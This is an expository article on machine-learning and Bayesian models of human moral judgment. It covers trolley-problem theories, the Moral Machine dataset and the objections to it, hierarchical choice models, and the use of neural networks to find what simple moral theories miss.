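# Machine-learning models of human moral decisions and what they add to hand-built theories

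## Theories of moral judgment and how a model predicts one

A machine-learning model of moral judgment takes a description of a case and predicts what people will judge to be right. Researchers fit such models to large records of past judgments. The largest comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered about forty million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare. Before records of that size existed, psychologists relied on hand-built theories, whose factors and form a researcher chose in advance, for example "maximize lives saved, with a penalty for intervening". Laboratories usually tested these theories on tens or hundreds of people. Learned models are interesting mainly because they may capture regularities that hand-built theories leave out.

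### The hand-built theories

Most of these theories developed around the trolley problem, a thought experiment introduced by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions trade one life for five, but people judge them differently. About four-fifths approve of the switch and about half approve of the push, according to earlier research that *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, builds on. Other surveys have found a clear majority against pushing. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to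 three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied substantially.

In utilitarian accounts, only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. This matches what people say about the switch but not the footbridge, where the number of lives at stake is the same. In deontological accounts, certain acts are wrong whatever good they do. One such rule, against using a person merely as a means, forbids the push but permits the switch. But deontology has no fixed list of rules, and Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, criticize it as an unsystematic model of judgment. A theory is hard to test if it doesn't specify which rules people apply or what happens when two of them conflict.

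According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the same person has both tendencies. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) sets out a version in which the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a fast, alarm-like emotional response, while slower, deliberate reasoning counts the lives lost and saved. Using the switch triggers no comparable alarm, so the reasoning prevails. Brain scans were consistent with this theory, as was a study of six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that matters for emotion. The patients answered switch-like cases normally but approved of direct, personal harm for a greater good more often than other people did.

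Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, separates the claim that automatic processes produce deontological judgments from the claim that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. Recent work has cast doubt on the claim about controlled reasoning. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 effects from experiments on 14,003 people that manipulated deliberate thinking, for instance by rushing them. The pooled effect ran in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, raise a more basic objection to inferring people's reasoning from their answers. If half of a sample would pull the lever, some of that half may have answered at random, made a mistake, or followed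 another outlook, such as virtue ethics, rather than reasoned as utilitarians.

The legal scholar John Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar borrows its model from linguistics. Speakers can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the rule, and *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) proposes that moral intuition works the same way. The mind, it suggests, breaks an action into a tree of component acts and applies unconscious rules to the tree. The study's 125 subjects largely agreed about which acts were permissible, but they gave widely different reasons and consistently failed to state the principles their answers followed. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) argues that two legal rules explain many trolley cases. One prohibits intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits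 harm as a side effect of achieving a greater good but forbids the same harm as a means to it.

### Why principles tested one at a time do not settle conflicts

Cushman and colleagues describe a test of double effect that Mikhail devised. The side track loops back to the main one, so a diverted trolley will still reach the five unless something stops it. In one version, a large man on the loop stops it with his body. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man standing in front of the object also dies. Subjects judged the first version worse even though neither involves pushing anyone, but the difference was much smaller than between the switch and footbridge cases.

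An experiment like this can establish that a principle counts, but the theories offer little help in determining how much it counts against other things. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether people who refuse to push one man to save five would refuse as confidently with a million workers on the track, and the loop result does not help answer this. Dual-process theory offers a sort of answer. Cushman and Young (2009), in *The Psychology of Dilemmas and the Philosophy of Morality*, report the proposal that when the two processes conflict, the more strongly activated one determines the judgment. But unless someone can measure the activation beforehand, this redescribes the judgment without predicting it. More generally, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, observe that many theories of moral decision-making are stated only in words and predict no more than that people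 will choose some option more often in one circumstance than in another.

It is also unclear whether people trade moral principles against each other at all. Greene's alarm-bell emotions are meant to be absolute, which would leave nothing to weigh. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, point out that trolley cases cannot test this because they permit only extreme answers. They instead gave subjects a war scenario. In one version, about six fewer soldiers die for every four civilians that a country kills by bombing. Subjects could choose no bombing, the maximum, or something in between, and many chose something in between. Their judgments across 21 versions also met a demanding standard of rational choice, which requires, roughly, that a single stable ranking of outcomes could have produced them all.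 Greene replied that dual-process theory does not rule out compromise judgments. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the process it describes still could not produce such consistent compromises. Whoever is right about the mechanism, people in this dilemma behaved as if moral considerations had exchange rates, which researchers can estimate from data.

### A choice model, with numbers

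A choice model gives each option a value by adding up its features, each multiplied by a number called its utility weight. It then converts the difference in value between options into a probability of choosing each one. Some features stand for outcomes, such as one more child saved. Deontological features stand for rules and have yes-or-no values, such as whether saving this side requires swerving.

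Suppose that a car will save three adults if it stays in its lane and two children if it swerves. Let each adult have a weight of 1.0 and each child 1.4, and let the need to swerve cost 0.5. Staying is then worth 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, and swerving is worth 2 × 1.4 − 0.5 = 2.3. The logistic rule converts the difference of 0.7 into a probability:

P(save the adults) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67

The model predicts that about 67% of choices will favor the adults. A difference of zero would give 50%, and larger differences move the figure toward 0 or 100% without reaching either.

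| Case | Value of staying | Value of swerving | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adults against two children | 3.0 | 2.3 | 67% |
| Same, with no penalty for swerving | 3.0 | 2.8 | 55% |
| Same as the first, with a third child | 3.0 | 3.7 | 33% |
| Same as the first, with one more adult on each side | 4.0 | 3.3 | 67% |

The rule goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden. McFadden proved that it follows if individuals' valuations vary around the shared values in a particular way, so the 67% can describe a group whose members disagree. In practice, the researcher picks the features, and logistic regression, a standard procedure, finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

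Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, wrote the older theories as weighted sums of features. Their "utilitarian" model consists only of a weight for each of the twenty kinds of character in the Moral Machine, such as a man or a dog. Their "deontological" model has two yes-or-no features, one for a side that the car must swerve to save and one for pedestrians who are crossing illegally. A hybrid model adds the two sums and has 22 weights. Double effect could be added in the same way, as a feature that marks a harm used as a means. The labels describe only the arithmetic, and treating them as findings about how people reason would invite Quinlan and Cohen's objection again. The "utilitarian" model is also only loosely utilitarian, since it allows a doctor's life to weigh more than another man's.

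### What a neural network may do that this model may not

The choice model is rigid, as the table shows. The penalty for swerving is 0.5 whoever is in the road, and adding one adult to each side changes nothing. People may not judge this way. They may mind swerving less when children are at stake, for example. This would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. A researcher can add interactions by hand, but Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations in a simple coding of the Moral Machine's features.

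A neural network learns which combinations of its inputs to use. It has layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, transforms it, and passes the result on. The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained had three layers of 32 units and more than three thousand adjustable numbers. It received 42 inputs: twenty for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the side the car was on, and one for the crossing signal. The hybrid model used the same information but, unlike the network, had to give each character the same weight on both sides, so that a girl on the left counted exactly as much as a girl on the right.

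That restriction is an example of a structured prior, an assumption that a researcher builds into a model before fitting it to data. Other examples are the choice of features, a hierarchy that ties each person's weights to those of a group, a set of explicit rules, and pretraining on the predictions of an older theory. A sound prior reduces the amount of data a model needs. In the earlier of the two papers by Agrawal and colleagues, choice models did well on datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, and the neural network overtook them only beyond roughly 100,000 decisions. If the prior is false, though, it keeps causing errors however much data the researcher adds.

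The network's flexibility also makes it less interpretable, so it is harder to tell which factors produced a prediction and how it combined them. Anyone can see from the worked example that having to swerve counts as much as half an adult, but no one can read such a weighting directly from a network's three thousand numbers.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

Held-out accuracy is the share of judgments a model predicts correctly among cases it was not trained on. Agrawal and colleagues held out about a fifth of their data. For the larger paper, they split the data by dilemma, so that memorizing dilemmas from training could not raise a model's score. In the earlier paper, a model that weighted every character equally, including pets, predicted 57.1% of held-out decisions correctly. Fitting a separate weight for each kind of character raised this to 73.2%.

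Accuracy has a blind spot. A prediction of 51% and a prediction of 99% earn the same credit when the person chooses as predicted. Two other measures use more of the information:

- **AUC**, the area under the curve, concerns ranking. Draw at random one decision in which the person saved the left side and one in which the person did not. AUC is the chance that the model gave "save the left side" a higher probability in the former. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.
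- **Log-likelihood** adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people actually made. In the worked example, a person who saves the adults contributes ln 0.67, or about −0.40, and one who saves the children contributes about −1.10. Totals closer to zero are better, and confident mistakes are expensive.

A model with more adjustable numbers can fit noise, so statisticians often penalize models for their size. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is twice the number of adjustable numbers minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. On very large datasets the penalty hardly matters, so AIC depends almost entirely on log-likelihood, and even a trivial gain in fit will give the bigger model the better score. Agrawal and colleagues report normalized AICs of 0.999 for their network and 1.052 for the hybrid model, which has 22 weights. Averaged over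 some three million held-out decisions, the penalty for the network's size is about 0.002, a small fraction of the gap between the two scores.

Disagreement among people limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. If 60% of people faced with a dilemma swerve and 40% stay, a model given only the dilemma can be right at most 60% of the time. The best accuracy such a model could reach across a set of dilemmas is called the noise ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues estimated it at 80.4% for the Moral Machine's pedestrian dilemmas by predicting the majority's recorded choice in each one. That estimate is probably too high, because a dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable. A model that also had information about the person answering could in principle exceed the ceiling.

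### Predicting, explaining and endorsing

A neural network that scores near the ceiling predicts judgments well but may not explain any of them. A choice model with a similar score offers a candidate explanation, that people respond to the model's features with roughly the weights it assigns, though a different set of features might fit the same choices equally well. Predicting or explaining a judgment is also different from endorsing it. Awad, Levine and colleagues note that a German commission on automated driving prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom a car should spare, while surveys found the public typically willing to spare the young over the old. The commission could have accepted all of a model's predictions about the public and still forbidden cars to act on them.

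## The Moral Machine data and a Bayesian model of shared moral weights

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other universities put the Moral Machine game online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Many models of moral choice are trained on these decisions, so what they can learn depends on how the game's questions were selected and what kind of people chose to answer them.

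### How the game builds its dilemmas

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car can stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and the player clicks on the outcome that seems better. The twenty characters are a man and a woman, each in ordinary, elderly, large, athletic, executive and doctor versions, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

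A session has thirteen dilemmas. One is entirely random. The other twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: female against male, young against old, fit against large, high against low social status, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. The program also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing with the signal, against it, or where there is no signal. In dilemmas with passengers, a concrete barrier blocks one of the lanes, and the passengers die if the car hits it.

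Within most contrasts, the program matches the two sides closely. A gender dilemma sets each female character against her male counterpart, such as a female doctor against a male doctor. An age dilemma sets a girl against a woman or an elderly woman. In a number dilemma, both sides have the same group, and one side has extra characters. This matching lets researchers attribute a difference in choices to the contrast itself.

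In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count about 26 million possible dilemmas, spread very unevenly across the contrasts. Age dilemmas use only 461 line-ups of characters, while number dilemmas use more than a million. Each contrast drew roughly six million answers, so age dilemmas average hundreds of answers each and number dilemmas fewer than one. Most number dilemmas therefore have too few answers to measure how much people disagree about exactly the same case.

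### What the players preferred

Awad and colleagues summarized each preference as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the probability of sparing characters with some attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over the dilemma's other features. The AMCE for age is 0.49. Since one side of an age dilemma is always younger, the two probabilities add up to one, and a difference of 0.49 means players spared the younger side about 75% of the time. The smallest AMCE, 0.06, is for staying on course rather than swerving, which players chose about 53% of the time.

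The three largest effects favor humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The next five favor pedestrians who cross legally, people of high status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. In a separate comparison of characters who appeared alone, the probability that players spared a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their results on the same nine effects are from the human ones.

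The effect sizes depend partly on the game's design. For most of the period, men always faced women in gender dilemmas and humans always faced pets in species dilemmas. The team later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. According to Awad and colleagues, giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve five of the six character effects and increase the effects of staying on course, being a pedestrian and crossing legally. The estimates of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course therefore don't show that people care eight times as much about age as about whether the car swerves.

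About 490,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six traits reversed any of the nine effects or changed one by as much as 0.1. For example, women favored female characters more than men did, but both favored them. Individual players could still disagree with each other, but knowing someone's income or religion is little help in predicting where that person will depart from the average.

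Countries differed more visibly. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 players, standardized their nine effects, and grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains many Confucian and Islamic countries, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America along with France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favored women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. The preferences for people crossing lawfully and for pedestrians over passengers were each about equally strong in all three clusters.

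The project's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries:

| Country | Cluster | More over fewer | Young over old | High over low status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Western | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
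| China | Eastern | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | Eastern | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mexico | Southern | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of zero means that its players had the weakest preference for larger groups among the 117 ranked countries, not that they ignored group size. The rescaling stretches every preference over the same range, and the clustering standardizes them in a similar way, so both emphasize differences between countries and hide how much the countries have in common.

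Some of the differences between countries correlate with their culture, institutions and income inequality. Players in individualistic cultures had stronger preferences than those in collectivistic cultures for saving the larger group and for saving the young. Players in countries with weak institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more unequal incomes distinguished more sharply between executives and homeless people. Players in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by an established values survey, also tended to make choices more like those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49.

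### Objections to the data

The players were volunteers who could afford internet access, as the science news service Inside Science pointed out, so they weren't a random sample. Awad and colleagues accept that the players may not match the population of any country, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They see the country-level correlations as an encouraging sign that the data are reliable. The correlations are evidence that the data reflect real cultural differences, but they don't show that the averages are accurate. If players everywhere were younger than their compatriots, for instance, the ranking of countries might be right while every estimate of the preference for the young was too high.

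A second objection is that the game's players know for sure who each character is and who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. The assumptions may have affected the results. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of debates about automated driving, describes research on risky and uncertain outcomes in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this did the most good. The Moral Machine's players had only a slight preference for staying on course.

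The objection with the most data behind it is that the game forces a choice. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender must still spare either the man or the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked roughly representative samples totaling 2,352 people in the United States and Britain what self-driving cars should do. About half chose between two options on each question, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

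With two options, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. With three options, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. Samples chosen to resemble the general population answered the two-option questions much as the Moral Machine's volunteers had, so self-selection, the first objection, probably does not explain the direction of the main effects, at least in these two countries.

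Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to test whether the third option had been attractive because it avoided the word "kill". This time the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans were asked which of two cars they would rather allow on the road, and 89.9% preferred one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

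In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the wording still matters. They note that the equal-treatment option could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. The change of wording between the first two studies had lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They add that players who wanted cars to treat people equally regardless of age could ignore age when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have been near zero.

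They also published new data from nine sliders that players could set after a session to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Overall, the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying versus swerving, the most common answer was equal treatment, which fits the small effects in the main data. The one clear mismatch was social status, where players had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

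The slider answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference from the earlier forced choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that players had moved, but those answers may also be biased, since people often adjust too little from a starting point. The two sides disagree less than their exchange implies, because equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status with both methods. The main conflict is over age, where most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment but the slider answers favored the young.

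Equal treatment also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people mainly want impartiality, meaning that victims' personal characteristics should not influence the choice. An impartial car could choose at random, alternate between the options, or always stay on course. The researchers offered each rule as a third option in dilemmas about age, status and gender, and participants found staying on course the most attractive.

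Players of the Moral Machine could have followed that last rule by never letting the car swerve. If 6% had done so and the rest had been indifferent to whether the car swerved, the effect of staying on course would have been 0.06, which is what Awad and colleagues found. Few players can therefore have treated staying on course as an overriding rule, unless a similar number leaned toward swerving. Perhaps seeing an athlete and a large man drawn side by side leads players to compare them, even if those players would endorse an impartial rule when offered one.

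The Moral Machine data are still useful for modeling, but they come from forced choices, which limits what a model's weights mean. If a fitted model gives female characters a positive weight, that weight describes how people choose when they must spare one side. It would badly mispredict what the same people say when they can decline to compare the characters.

### Learning one person's weights from a few answers

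The AMCEs are averages over millions of players, so they don't predict how a given player will decide a given dilemma. A choice model could, but it would need that player's utility weights, and thirteen answers are far too few to estimate so many. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) therefore estimated each player's weights using other players' answers as well as the player's own. They extended a theory from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017), in which people learn moral principles by observing others in their group. Each principle is a weight on an abstract concept such as kinship.

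The model first turns each outcome into a list of 24 numbers that describe who survives. Most count characters, so if two elderly men survive, the entry for elderly men is 2. The others describe the situation. If three survivors were crossing on a red light, the red-light entry is 3. The hybrid model in Agrawal and colleagues' work instead has a single yes-or-no feature for an illegal crossing, however many people are involved.

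A table of zeros and ones, the matrix A, then converts the 24 numbers into 18 abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor counts once toward "female" and once toward "doctor". From here on it is an ordinary choice model. If Θ is the list of 24 numbers and w is the player's list of 18 weights, the value of an outcome is:

u(Θ) = w · AΘ

The logistic rule then turns the difference in value between swerving and staying into a probability of swerving.

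The matrix is a structured prior. It assumes that being a doctor adds the same amount to the value of a man and of a woman, so an answer about a male doctor also provides information about female doctors. If players valued male and female doctors differently in a way that their general attitude to men and women didn't explain, the model could not represent that difference. Kim and colleagues wrote the matrix by hand and suggest that a future model might learn the features from data.

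The next assumption concerns the players. The model treats the weights of person i as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in 18 dimensions, that belongs to the person's group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the list of average weights in the group, which Kim and colleagues interpret as its moral norms, and Σ_g is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how much members of the group differ in the weight they give each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of weights vary together. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's weights while assuming that they come from a distribution the group shares.

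An invented example with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose that the weight on youth averages 1.0 in a group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One player's answers, taken alone, point to a weight of −0.5, but so few answers leave a standard error of 1.0. Bayesian estimation combines the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the squared uncertainty. The group's precision is 1/0.25 = 4 and the player's is 1/1 = 1, so the estimate is roughly:

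(4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 5 = 0.7

The model estimates that this player favors the young slightly less than average. If the player gave many more answers that fit this pattern and the standard error fell to 0.25, the player's precision would rise to 16 and the estimate would fall to −0.2. The group average strongly affects a person's estimate at first, but its influence shrinks as the person gives more answers.

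The covariances let the model use one weight to estimate another. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, which a culture will probably value together. If the two weights have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, finding that someone's weight on infancy is 0.5 above average raises the estimate of their weight on pregnancy by 0.4, even if none of their dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

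With 18 features there are 153 such correlations. Their prior is the LKJ distribution, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, with its one parameter, η, set to 2, which mildly favors weak correlations. With only two features, the prior probability density of a correlation ρ would be proportional to 1 − ρ², which is highest at zero and falls to zero for a perfect correlation. The prior on the group's average weights is a normal distribution centered on zero, so it favors no kind of character before the model is fitted to any answers.

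Bayes' rule ties these pieces together. Given the answers, the probability of any combination of individual weights, group averages and covariances is proportional to the product of four terms:

P(answers | individual weights) × P(individual weights | averages, covariances) × P(averages) × P(covariances)

The first term rewards weights that fit people's choices, and the second penalizes weights that would be unusual in the group. The remaining terms are the priors. The model estimates everything at once, so the group's averages come from the same people whose weights they help to estimate.

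Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,287 answers from 99 players in Denmark. The model has 18 individual weights for each player, or 1,782 in total. Because there are more weights than answers, the data could not determine them without the assumption of a shared distribution. Using that assumption, the model produced a profile of the Danish group and profiles of three of its members that differed noticeably from one another.

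### What the three benchmarks isolate

To test predictions, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 players who had finished a session and used each player's first thirteen answers. From these players they took samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the last five. Those eight answers include at most two of the dilemmas designed around age, and on average about one. The same is true of each of the other contrasts, so the test shows how well a model predicts answers from very little evidence about each person.

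They compared the full model with three simpler ones, each of which lacks some of its parts:

| Model | Describes outcomes by | Whose weights | Link between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 original variables | One set for everyone | All share the same weights |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everyone | All share the same weights |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person | None |
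| Full model | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person | Shared group distribution |

Benchmarks 1 and 2 differ only in the matrix, so the gap between them measures the gain from abstraction. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to individual weights, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model to the hierarchy. As the samples grew, accuracy rose for the first two benchmarks and the full model. It necessarily stayed flat for benchmark 3, because that model treats people as unrelated, so one player's answers don't improve its predictions for another. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the comparison shows the direction of the gains more clearly than their size.

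Two of these gaps reflect more than one difference between the models. The full model learns covariances between weights and Benchmarks 2 and 3 do not, so some of the gain attributed to individual weights or to the hierarchy may come from those correlations. A hierarchical model without correlations would have separated the two effects, but the benchmarks did not include one. The comparison also does not show that national groups help. The model treated each sample of players from the whole website as a single group, so it learned what Moral Machine players have in common across countries.

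Even the largest training set was small, with 1,024 answers (128 × 8). The neural network in Agrawal and colleagues' earlier paper needed about 100 times as many before it began to outperform choice models.

### Hard dilemmas and slow answers

The website also recorded how long players took to decide each dilemma. In many kinds of two-way decision, people take longer when the evidence for either option is weak. If the model's probabilities reflect how people weigh the options, dilemmas with probabilities near 50% should take longer than those with probabilities near 0% or 100%.

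Kim and colleagues tested this on 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American players, leaving out answers that took more than two minutes because those players may have walked away. They measured the model's certainty about each judgment as the distance between the predicted probability of swerving and 0.5. Players answered faster on average when the certainty was higher. The model did not use response times, so this result is some independent support for the model.

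This support is limited, though, because the paper reports no such test for the benchmarks, and any model that can tell lopsided dilemmas from balanced ones might have passed it. Other features of a dilemma, such as how long it takes to read, could also produce the pattern. A choice between saving five people and saving a dog is easy, but it may also be quicker to read than a choice between two mixed groups of pedestrians at a crossing signal.

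They propose using response times as evidence. A quick decision suggests that the player valued the two outcomes very differently, and a slow one suggests a near tie, so a timed answer carries more information than the choice alone. Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response time as a third aid to learning from few answers, alongside abstraction and the relation between individuals and their society.

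Weights for individuals do not determine what a car should do when the individuals disagree, and Kim and colleagues do not address that question. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) did so in *A voting based system for ethical decision making*, using data from 1.3 million Moral Machine players. Their system learns a model of people's preferences and, when a dilemma arises, combines those preferences by a voting rule. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in describing voters by learned weights, but its voters are 137 countries. In one of its tests, a country counts as approving of a policy if the two agree on more than half of the simulated dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. Treating each country as a single voter omits the disagreements within it, which the hierarchical model was built to represent.

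### A neural network against the Bayesian model

The hierarchical model assumes that weights follow a normal distribution within a group, but they might not. For example, most people could be nearly indifferent to social status while a minority cares about it intensely, which would give the distribution a long tail on one side. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) examines how much this mismatch matters by comparing the Bayesian model with a neural network on simulated players.

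The first simulated population had normally distributed weights, with averages and covariances based roughly on those Kim and colleagues had inferred for the Danes. Five more populations had the same averages and covariances but different degrees of skew. Each population supplied 3,000 players, 1,000 of them for testing. Every player answered thirteen dilemmas by the logistic rule.

Three models then predicted the answers. The Bayesian model had a large advantage because it was given the population's true averages and covariances, which a researcher would normally have to estimate. Its only incorrect assumption was that the weights were normally distributed, when they were skewed. A maximum-likelihood model estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone, much like benchmark 3. The network learned directly from the dilemmas and answers of up to 2,000 other players, without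 estimating anyone's weights.

The network outperformed the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed. The Bayesian model beat the maximum-likelihood model in every population, so even a wrong assumption about the group was better than none. The network also did better in more skewed populations than in less skewed ones. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* says this is probably because the normal distribution is the least predictable one for a given amount of variation, which makes skewed populations easier to predict.

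The network achieved this without any information about the individuals it was tested on. Training it further on eight answers from each person made no significant difference, and the final version, which left that step out, gave every player the same prediction for the same dilemma. For these populations, a good model of the typical player predicted choices better than individual weights that relied on a false assumption. That might change in a population whose members differed more from one another. The network also seemed to use information about the group that was largely separate from the information about each person used by the maximum-likelihood model, so combining the two could improve on both.

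The simulation shows that the normal assumption makes the model less accurate if people's weights are skewed enough, but not whether real people's weights are that skewed. It also can't show whether people decide by adding up weights, because every simulated player used the same additive formula as the Bayesian model. The simulated choices therefore contained no interactions between features for the network to learn. Finding such interactions requires real people's choices, which Agrawal and colleagues used to train their network.

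## Using a neural network to find what a simple moral theory leaves out

The hybrid model described earlier gives each kind of character a fixed weight and subtracts fixed penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. If people combine these considerations differently, the model's errors will follow a regular pattern, which should be detectable in a large record of real choices. Agrawal and colleagues developed Scientific Regret Minimization (SRM) to find such patterns and published the final version in 2020. They tested it on 15,226,477 Moral Machine judgments, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

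### Why so much data is hard to use

Psychologists usually decide whether a factor belongs in a model by testing whether its effect is statistically significant, that is, larger than chance would plausibly produce. With fifteen million judgments, nearly every effect is significant. If a researcher split the judgments into two equal groups, a difference of 0.05 percentage points between the groups would pass the usual test. AIC does not help on a dataset this large either, as explained earlier.

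There are also too many possible factors to try. About 11,000 are combinations of three inputs, far more combine four or more, and the one that matters may be among these larger combinations. For instance, whether a dilemma sets only people against only pets depends on every kind of character on both sides.

One traditional way to narrow the search is to study a model's residuals. The researcher fits a simple model, looks for something shared by the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, adds it to the model as a feature and repeats the process. On a very large dataset this tends to fail too, because the largest residuals are mostly due to chance. The recorded answers to every dilemma differ somewhat from the true figure by chance, and the more dilemmas there are, the larger the largest of these deviations will be. If the noise follows a bell curve, the largest deviation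 is typically a little under three standard deviations among 100 dilemmas and about five among a million.

### The argument for a network as the reference

SRM keeps this procedure but compares the simple model with a neural network trained on the same data. Agrawal and colleagues look for the cases where the two models' predictions differ. The name comes from regret minimization in machine learning. A model should be penalized only for errors it could have avoided, and if the network predicts a case correctly, that is evidence that the case was predictable.

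Their justification is a short piece of algebra. For a dilemma x, let f(x) be the true share of people who would choose a given option, g(x) the simple model's prediction, and y the share in the data. Assume that y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The raw residual is y − g(x), and its expected square is:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the simple model's true error, which is what the researcher wants to find. Expanding the square also produces a term that multiplies the noise by the true error, but it averages to zero because the two are unrelated. The noise variance remains no matter how good the theory becomes.

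Now let f̂(x) be the network's prediction. The smoothed residual is f̂(x) − g(x), and its expected square is:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Two terms that depend on the network's errors have replaced the noise variance, σ². The last term is the network's average squared error. The middle term measures whether the errors tend to go in the same direction as the gap between the truth and the simple model. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smoothed residuals follow the true ones more closely than raw residuals do when these two terms add up to less than σ². A network's errors shrink as its training data grow, so this should happen with a large enough dataset.

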